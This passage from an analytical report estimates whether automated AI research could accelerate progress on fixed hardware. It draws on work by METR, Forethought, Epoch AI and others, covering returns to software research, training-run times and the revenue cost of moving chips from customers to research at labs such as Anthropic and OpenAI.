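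Kwa, a METR researcher, instead starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, which gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or 2.8. The result barely changes with how well code can replace other research work, but depends more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and people also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand. After allowing for this, Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagree.

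This speed-up applies only to the researchers' work. To estimate the effect on overall progress, Kwa uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt that raises labor to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make progress only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic seems to think that labor matters much less. Its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt interprets this as about 40 times, doubts it, and guesses that 5 times would be enough. Each of these figures implies a power for labor, and so a prediction for a surge on fixed chips:

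| Source | Labor speed-up that doubles progress | Implied power of labor | Progress if researchers became 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | 40 times | 0.19 | 2.4 times |
| Greenblatt's guess | 5 times | 0.43 | 7.3 times |
| Kwa's calculation | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 12.6 times |

Unlike its critics, Anthropic can see its own experiments, but it has not published how it arrived at its estimate. Greenblatt and Kwa are extrapolating from general arguments about research. METR's later finding that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace would favor the lower two rows if the staff's real speed-up was near 4. But Anthropic was adding chips during that doubling, and by Kwa's formula, tripling a lab's compute in a year is enough on its own to speed up its research 1.6-fold.

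#### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use similar figures to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or people. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They assume that labs' research inputs and software efficiency have both tripled every year, so that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points, so a one-point rise takes about 15% more efficiency. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

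Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little measurable help. If the reported fourfold gain in productivity is real and came entirely over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining.

The conclusion depends on the rate of software progress. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho believes, rather than threefold, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the 9% measures researchers' productivity and doesn't account for their fixed supply of chips. Applying Kwa's power of 0.55 reduces it to about 5%, below either threshold. And if much of the tenfold progress came from larger training runs, the lower threshold is too low for a lab that can't do them. The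 published numbers put the loop close enough to the threshold that different reasonable assumptions give opposite answers.

### Labs with few chips

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a lab that did well with fewer chips than its rivals. Within months, it came close to matching OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, with less training compute. The best Chinese models still follow the leaders fairly closely. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 was the strongest model on the index with openly published parameters. Before Z.ai sold shares in January, it spent less than 3% as much on research compute as OpenAI.

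If Z.ai had reached that level by its own efforts, it would be strong evidence that good research can replace chips. But followers can learn from published work which ideas succeed, and so skip many experiments that the leaders had to run. They also benefit from general software progress. If that progress cuts the compute needed for a given model tenfold each year, waiting six months cuts it to about a third. That would explain only a small part of the difference between the two budgets, though Z.ai has probably spent more since its share sale.

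Followers can also train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho, in Epoch AI's review, thinks distillation may have helped DeepSeek catch up with o1, but he cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that it does not explain all of the Chinese labs' success. Ho also notes that distillation only reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities. A lab that is already in front has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't use distillation to repeat what DeepSeek did.

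The success of chip-poor labs would be more relevant if leading labs adopted their discoveries. One clear case comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, where training takes less than two minutes. According to METR, contestants invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and developers have since adopted it widely. A research surge on fixed chips would need many more discoveries like Muon, and this one success does not show how many other speedrun tricks failed on larger models.

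## How far software gains could go on fixed hardware, and how fast

A surge could fade even in a lab that never ran short of experiments, because software improvements get harder to find. The surge keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds enough research capacity to more than make up for the next one being harder to find. Eth and Davidson measure these returns to software research with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done on the problem so far) doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because they can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher or because each copy has improved by an equivalent amount.

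In Eth and Davidson's simplest example, a lab's chips run a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double its efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes the pair a month and a half if it requires three papers, or three months if it requires six. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first, because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

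The general rule follows from the definition. For software to double once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. At r = 0.8 it takes 1.19 times as long, and at r = 1 every doubling takes the same time.

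Suppose the first doubling takes one month. At r = 1.25, each later doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 0.87, 0.76 and 0.66 months. The first ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 5.8 months, and the next ten take six weeks. The infinite series adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 months, so software would become infinitely good within eight months if nothing else intervened.

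At r = 0.8 the lab would get nearly seven doublings in the first year and three in the second. Progress would be fast at first but would then fizzle. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that AI now gains about six doublings a year from software and hardware together, so even this lab could match today's pace for a year without new chips.

### Why the series would take longer

The worked example assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work, and they would have to share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in a 2025 paper for Forethought, allow for both by adding a factor p to the exponent:

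time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

They set p at about 0.3 by multiplying 0.5, labor's share of the credit for software progress, by 0.6, an adjustment for duplicated work. Doubling the number of copies then speeds up research by only 23%. The table compares this with the version in which p is 1. The first doubling takes a month in every row.

| r | p | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Doublings in the first 12 months | When the series runs out |
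|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.87 | No limit | 7.7 months |
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 16 | 25 months |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 9.5 | Never |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 6.8 | Never |

Whether progress accelerates still depends on r, not p. But p lengthens the timeline from eight months to two years and makes r less important at the start.

The need for new training data would slow progress further. Labs now improve their data partly by paying experts for demonstrations and by having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once models are better than the experts, they will have to produce better data than any that exists. They will also have to learn techniques that other AI systems have just invented, without the millions of tutorials and code samples that today's models learned current methods from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that these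 handicaps would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. The author would be surprised if they made an explosion take more than twice as long. If every doubling took 50% longer, for example, the 7.7-month series would take just under a year. Nobody has measured whether the proportional slowdown stays the same from one step to the next.

### Is r above 1?

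Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates, whose central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

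None of these fields had a fixed stock of chips, so Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiments no longer get more compute each year | 3 |
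| Researchers can no longer look for methods that work only at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
| By 2030, researchers will have found many of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the middle of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that r starts above 1.

Several of the adjustments to r are judgment calls, and reasonable changes to them would push r below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to account for the fixed supply of compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that fixed compute cuts the gains from research labor by two-thirds, which would be enough to leave r well below 1. The adjustment for scale is also open to dispute. Forethought's paper on data accepts that holding training compute constant might halve r, and that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Davidson and Houlden had already cut r by nearly half for this reason,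 but that was before Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains depended on larger training runs.

The last row, however, may reduce r too much, because it assumes that full automation arrives around 2030. If automation came in 2027, the same method would leave r at about 1.5, unless labs had used up the easy improvements faster than expected.

Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists, reviewed the possible obstacles to rapid acceleration in a note for METR (2026). These include shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training and running models, and the chance that AI gets better at some research tasks but not others. They did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and they could not rule out an extended period of rapid acceleration.

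### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden used these estimates to simulate what would happen after a lab fully automated its research. They assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labor would grow 900-fold. They also held compute constant from then on.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with such a workforce speeding up software progress by a median of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32. They chose a median lower than the three estimates below, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy gains. Five AI researchers had estimated that the workforce would make overall progress 5 times faster on average, which Davidson and Houlden convert to 10 times for software alone because software accounts for about half of progress. When the same researchers estimated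 each source of improvement separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple formula gives 15, because thirty times as many copies multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making them thirty times faster multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how much better software could get. A person's brain does roughly 10²⁴ calculations to learn everything they know by adulthood. If the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, matching the efficiency of human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude. They allow for a gain of two to six orders of magnitude.

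They then add four to ten orders of magnitude for improving on the brain. The largest part comes from the fact that people get very little training for the size of their brains. If the rule that developers use to balance a language model's size against its training data also held for brains, a better balance would make learning tens of thousands of times more efficient. Further gains would come from clearer teaching material, learning algorithms free of biological constraints, and copies that share their internal states directly instead of talking. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate of tenfold growth a year in effective compute.

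This guess is the weakest input, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. One of the largest measured gains, a 700-fold fall in the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, is less than three orders of magnitude. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so the guess also affects how soon progress begins to slow.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different input values. In the results, a "year of progress" means the progress that chips and software together have recently made in a year. The gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT was three years of progress by this measure.

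| Progress from software alone | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, which rounds these to roughly 60% and 20% for a year. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, because the simulation starts earlier, when more improvements are left to find.

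In a single run with every input at its median, most of the speedup comes at the start. Software at first doubles every 11 days, compared with every three months before the surge. The pace then rises by only another third, peaks after nearly five months and declines. The lab gets three years' worth of progress in a little over seven months, and between four and five years' worth in twelve.

Most of this comes from the initial eightfold jump, so the result depends more on that number than on whether r is slightly above or below 1. If the jump were fourfold, three years' progress would take about 15 months. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which puts no ceiling on research speed, so a shortage of chips for experiments could slow progress further. With a ceiling of 2.8, one of the lower values calculated earlier, three years' progress would take at least 21 months.

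### The time each training run takes

Better software helps the AI researchers only after the lab has put it into the models they run on. In the plain example at r = 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes about a week and the thirty-first about eleven hours, but a new leading model currently takes about three months to train.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the generation time as the length of one cycle of the feedback loop, from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. If that time can never fall below a week, the loop can run at most 52 times a year. In the paper's analysis, capability then stays finite however much each generation improves on the last, although it can still grow faster than exponentially.

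Infinitely many generations can fit before a fixed date only if generation times shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, the total is twice the length of the first. If the second takes half of the first's time, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total grows without limit. Forethought expects generation times to reach some minimum, which would end the most explosive phase.

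A lab can make training runs shorter by giving up some capability. Eth and Davidson give the example of an algorithm that makes training 30 times more efficient. The lab could use a factor of three to finish the run in a third of the time and the remaining factor of ten to improve the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long.

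How much retraining delays a surge depends on whether the lab starts shortening its training runs in advance. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson first considers a lab that automates gradually. He supposes that software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. To keep up, the lab also has to halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so progress takes only about 20% longer to accelerate.

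He then considers a lab that automates suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today but training runs are still long. The delay is much longer in this case. The table shows how many months pass before the series runs out.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
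| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

All three rows describe strong surges. At Davidson and Houlden's later medians, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace doubled, even if r never fell. Adding retraining to their simulation barely changes the results, because they had already allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up.

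Anthropic's progress in 2026 looks more like gradual automation than a sudden jump. This favors the shorter delay, but only if labs are also shortening their training runs, and no lab has published evidence of doing so.

A lab can make some improvements without a new model. It can fine-tune its AI researchers, give them better tools and prompts, or run the same model with less precise numbers so that each copy needs less computing. The column without retraining shows what would happen if such methods were enough. They probably wouldn't be enough for long, since Davidson and Houlden think the gains may shrink quickly when the underlying model stays the same.

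### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Using a single value of r assumes that a much better researcher is equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

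Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, or needs less compute for it, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, the most research the lab could do is

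maximum research = what the human staff could do alone ÷ (1 − share automated)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, the lab can do at most about 6 times as much research as its staff could alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is about 370 times.

Gains in capability alone wouldn't produce an explosion either. If AI learns to do more tasks but each copy needs as much compute as before, the lab has to spread the same number of copies over more work. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, so the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

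Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading labs about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. At that value, the plain example would take nearly two years to run out instead of eight months.

Estimating the capability returns takes more steps. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above 1. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so a model that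 can do four-hour tasks in the test may not be able to do ordinary research tasks of the same length.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges cover only the published evidence, which is poor.

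Whether an explosion occurs depends most on how quickly the compute needed to run AI falls. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combined four estimates of the speed of these gains, ranging from 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest is based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements unrelated to scale added up to only 2.6-fold over eleven years. Used alone, the lowest estimate implies efficiency returns of about 0.1, while the highest implies about 1.4.

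Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out compute for training and experiments, though Tadepalli calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A lab could therefore meet both conditions and still run short of chips. The model also excludes full automation and does not separately account for AI choosing research directions better than any person could. Full automation or better research choices might make an explosion more likely.

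### When a surge would turn to chips

The models suggest that a strong surge on fixed chips could deliver several years of progress within 7 to 21 months, depending mainly on the size of the initial jump. The time until a series runs out ranges from just over a month to more than two years. These times are useful only for comparing speeds, since software limits or training times would slow progress before then.

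Software progress would begin to slow once r fell below 1. At Davidson and Houlden's median values, that happens nearly five months into the surge. In roughly 40% of cases, r starts below 1, so progress begins to slow immediately. The lab could keep improving its software in either case. In the median run, software is still improving nearly six times as fast after a year as it did before the surge.

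But the lab would want more chips well before it needed them. Doubling its chips would double both the number of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, this would speed up research by about 50% at any point in the surge. A doubling of software speeds up later research by at most 3 or 4%, because it also uses up some of the easier ideas. A lab in a race would therefore have reason to order chips on the first day. If it waited for software progress to slow, it would not place the order until five months into the surge.

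## What it costs to move chips from customers to research

On the first day of a surge, a lab could get more research compute by reassigning chips that serve customers. The switch could happen within a day, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. But the lab can do this only once, and it would lose the revenue those chips bring in.

The gain depends on how the lab already divides its chips. If research has a share s of them, and the lab moves a fraction f of the chips that serve customers, then

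research compute afterwards ÷ before = 1 + f × (1 − s) ÷ s

The table applies this to three research shares: one-half, like OpenAI's in 2025; two-thirds; and about 73%, Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026. The last column shows how long a fleet growing fourfold a year would take to add as much research compute if the split stayed the same.

| Research share | Gain from halving service | Gain from ending service | Equivalent fleet growth |
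|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 6 months |
| 67% | 25% | 50% | 3.5 months |
| 73% | 18% | 37% | 2.7 months |

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing faster. At that rate, a lab that turned away every customer would gain as much computing power as it would from three to six months of ordinary growth. Another six months of growth would double its computing power again, but the lab could not repeat the gain from cutting off customers.

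At Davidson and Houlden's median values, doubling a lab's chips speeds up research by about 50%. By the same calculation, increasing them by half speeds it up by about 27%.

The lab could gain more from moving chips by giving all of them to whatever its research lacked most. By the earlier estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI could run 150 tests, each 1% the size of its largest training run, while that run was under way. Its serving chips, about 840,000 H100-equivalents, could have run another 230. Ending service would have doubled total research compute but multiplied the number of these tests by two and a half.

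### What AI 2027 expected and what labs did

In the supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean also forecasts how the leading lab would divide its chips as AI took over research, and calls this part a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Producing training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
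| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The supplement's summary puts the final share for customers at about 20%, which is closer to the table's average for the whole of 2027.

In this forecast, experiments take more of their added share of compute from training runs than from customers. Customers still get more chips, because the fleet grows from an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 15 million at the end of 2027. Their 13% share of the larger fleet is nearly 2 million, compared with 1.1 million in 2026. The share for research, which is everything except serving customers and monitoring, rises from 70% to 83%. That increase adds less than a fifth to research compute, while the growth of the fleet nearly quadruples it.

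OpenAI at first shifted a larger share of its compute spending toward customers. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, it spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers in 2024. Serving therefore took 31%, close to the 30% Dean expected for 2025, but the actual 2025 share was about half. OpenAI's research compute still grew because its total compute spending was rising so fast.

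Anthropic has since moved in the direction Dean forecast, and its serving share of about 27% in the first half of 2026 almost matches the 28% in the table. It got there by giving research most of its new capacity, not by taking chips away from customers. It spent about $2.4 billion on serving in those six months, nearly as much as the $2.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025.

A lab in a surge could go further and give research all of its new chips. Suppose a lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers doubles its fleet in six months and holds the customer share at its original size. Research compute triples, rather than doubling as it would under an even split, and existing customers keep the service they had. The lab gives up sales growth, and new or busier customers start to run into limits.

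### Which chips can move

Anthropic routinely moves chips between customers and research. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarizes an interview with Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer. According to Rao, Anthropic spent years building software that lets it shift Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips between model development, its own staff's use of Claude, and customers. It plans for the upper end of its demand forecasts and reassigns chips if demand is lower.

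Some chips are much better at running models than at training them. One of Dean's examples is Cerebras's WSE-3, which reads its memory about 2,600 times as fast as Nvidia's B200 but has less than a quarter as much memory. A lab would need a dozen WSE-3s just to hold Kimi K2.6, and training a model takes more memory than running it, because the chips also have to store the corrections to each parameter. But a surge would include plenty of work that suits such chips. In Dean's forecast, running AI researchers and producing training data together take 28% of the lab's compute at the end of 2027, twice as much as customers get.

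The network between chips restricts large training runs more than experiments. OpenAI rented compute from at least three companies in 2024, and Dean thought it unlikely that its chips were connected well enough for a training run on more than about 100,000 H100s. Chips that serve customers from scattered sites would be hard to add to such a run. They could still run separate experiments, since a test that needs 3,600 H100-equivalents fits in one data centre.

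Anthropic also can't freely move the chips that cloud companies use to sell Claude, which made up roughly a tenth of its computing in 2025. If that tenth is still unavailable for research and is included in the 27%, ending all other service to customers would increase Anthropic's research compute by 23% instead of 37%.

Serving chips would be cheapest to move to research at night, when customers use them less. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that customers' use spikes while people are awake, whereas training runs around the clock. No lab publishes its daily load, but suppose half of the serving chips stood idle for 12 hours a day. Using them for research during those hours would lose no revenue. It would add 25% to research compute if the lab split its compute evenly between serving and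 research, and 9% at Anthropic's split.

Labs probably use some of this slack already. Axios' *AI's compute wars* cites a source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money. Anthropic also sells discounted processing for jobs that can wait, which fills quiet hours with paying work.

### The revenue a moved chip would have earned

Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. According to Dina, that figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the company bought about half of its compute on expensive short-term contracts. At two dollars of sales per dollar of compute, moving $1 billion of chip time to research would seem to cost $2 billion in sales.

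The average revenue per dollar of serving compute is much higher, because that ratio divides revenue by all compute, including research chips that serve no customers. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives quarterly revenues that total $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Dividing this by the $2.4 billion that serving cost gives about $6.80 of revenue per dollar. If serving took a third of the compute, the upper limit of Downing's estimate, the figure would still be about $5.50.

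Renting one H100-equivalent at $1.50 to $2 an hour costs $13,000 to $17,500 a year. If each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $6.80, that chip earns roughly $90,000 to $120,000 a year, so moving 100,000 of them to research would cost $9 to $12 billion in annual sales. Ending all service in the first half of 2026 would have given Anthropic's researchers 37% more compute and cost the company its entire $16.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic would still have had to pay for the chips, and its cash would have limited how long it could do so.

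#### Average and marginal revenue

These figures are averages, but a lab would first move chips that earn less than average. For a small shift, the relevant number is marginal revenue, the sales lost by moving the next chip.

Marginal revenue can be close to zero on flat-rate subscriptions. Heim points out that heavy users on these plans often consume more computing than their fee covers. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses $300 worth of chip time. If a tighter limit halves that use and the subscriber stays, the lab frees $150 of chip time and loses no revenue. At the lab's average revenue per dollar of chip time, freeing the same amount would have cost it about $1,000 in sales.

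A lab can save only a limited amount this way. According to Sacra, subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers who pay by use brought in the rest. Anthropic has not published how many chips each group uses. If subscribers use 40% of the serving chips, for instance, dropping all of them would lose Anthropic about half as much revenue per freed chip as the average serving chip brings in.

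Further cuts could cost more than the average. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and a business that can't rely on a tenth of its requests being answered may take all of them to a competitor. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract, so little would stop such a customer from leaving.

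If other customers are waiting for compute, moving a chip to research may mean giving up a lot of revenue, even if the chip earns little now. Rao said that Anthropic could bring in billions of dollars more by selling the compute its own employees use. The company keeps that compute, which suggests that it already values some internal use more than the sales it gives up.

#### Renting instead

When spare chips are available, renting them is usually cheaper than taking chips from customers. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices it described as significantly higher than in its long contracts. Even at double the usual price, a lab would pay two dollars for chip time that normally costs one, well below the average revenue from using that time to serve customers.

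The short-term compute was still expensive. Anthropic blamed it for most of a $567 million operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A lab would turn to the chips it uses to serve customers mainly when nobody had spare ones to rent, when it couldn't wait for a deal, or when it didn't want a supplier to know it needed more.

#### A surge could lower the price

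Better software would let the lab serve the same customers with fewer chips. According to the summary of Rao's interview, a new generation of models now commonly costs a third as much to serve as the previous one. If customer demand stayed the same, that would free two-thirds of the serving chips. Moving them to research would raise research compute by 67% if the lab had split its compute evenly between customers and research, and by 25% at Anthropic's split.

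Customers normally ask for more when prices fall. When Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its largest model, with version 4.5, usage rose by much more than the price had fallen. In a surge, the lab could refuse the extra demand and keep the chips for research, but to free those chips it would first have to release some of its efficiency gains to customers.

Competition might also lower the cost of moving chips to research, because a lab gives up less revenue when each chip earns less from customers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

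### What customers noticed in 2026

Labs ran short of serving capacity in the spring of 2026. Scientific American reports that in late March some of Claude's heaviest users used up an allowance meant to last five hours in 20 minutes, and they complained widely online. Anthropic announced that use during peak hours would count more heavily against the limits, and it stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Axios also reports outages.

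Competitors reacted too. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits.

This shortage was mild compared with what a large shift to research would cause. Anthropic's capacity had not kept up as its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in the first quarter, but it was not withdrawing service on a large scale. A lab that moved half of its serving chips to research in a week would have to turn away about half of its customers' requests, and everyone who used its products would notice.

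Customers would have a harder time working out the cause, because a sudden rush of demand produces the same limits and outages as a transfer of chips to research. Labs can also save computing power less conspicuously, for example by sending more questions to a smaller model or having the model think for less time. A few weeks before the limits tightened, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. A lab that made such a change without announcing it could free some chips before anyone was sure what had happened.

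The spring also gives some evidence on marginal revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, just after the limits tightened, so moderate rationing did not obviously hurt sales. Sales might have grown faster without it, but a lab with more demand than it can serve can evidently limit some customers' use and still grow.

Anthropic protected its research during the shortage. Rao said the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Podcast Digest infers that Anthropic deliberately chose the limits to spare its researchers, though it doesn't quote Rao saying so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity.

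OpenAI seems to have freed up chips by cutting a product instead. It began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding tool Codex was climbing to four million developers a week. Nobody outside the company knows whether its researchers also gave up chips.

Both labs sought more compute instead of making a lasting choice between research and customers. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending over the year. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May, and according to the summary of Rao's interview, that capacity was meant for consumers and individual professionals.

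## Capacity already on order, and how long new chips and power take

A lab that begins a surge also has capacity on the way from contracts it signed months or years earlier. Only the capacity that arrives before the surge ends can contribute to it.

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company described them to investors before selling shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended prospectus of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing and supporting infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate of compute spending, Anthropic would take about 23 years to spend that much.

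Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of the obligations to fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. A surge lasting those first 12 months could draw on about 8% of the total.

### What Anthropic has ordered

About $276 billion of the total is in minimum-spend contracts with three cloud companies, under which Anthropic pays a set amount even if it uses less capacity. The table combines terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

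| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | After such a breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered |

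If Anthropic's spending with Google or Amazon falls below the minimum, it pays the difference. For example, if the minimum for some period were $10 billion and Anthropic used $8 billion worth of computing, it would owe the other $2 billion and get nothing for it. In a surge, Anthropic would leave hardly any capacity idle, so this penalty would matter less than how many chips the money bought and when they arrived. A minimum set in dollars doesn't specify the number of chips or their delivery dates.

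The agreements with SpaceXAI are much easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity, on terms that run into 2029. According to Zinner, the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent per month on all its compute in the third quarter. But the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' notice.

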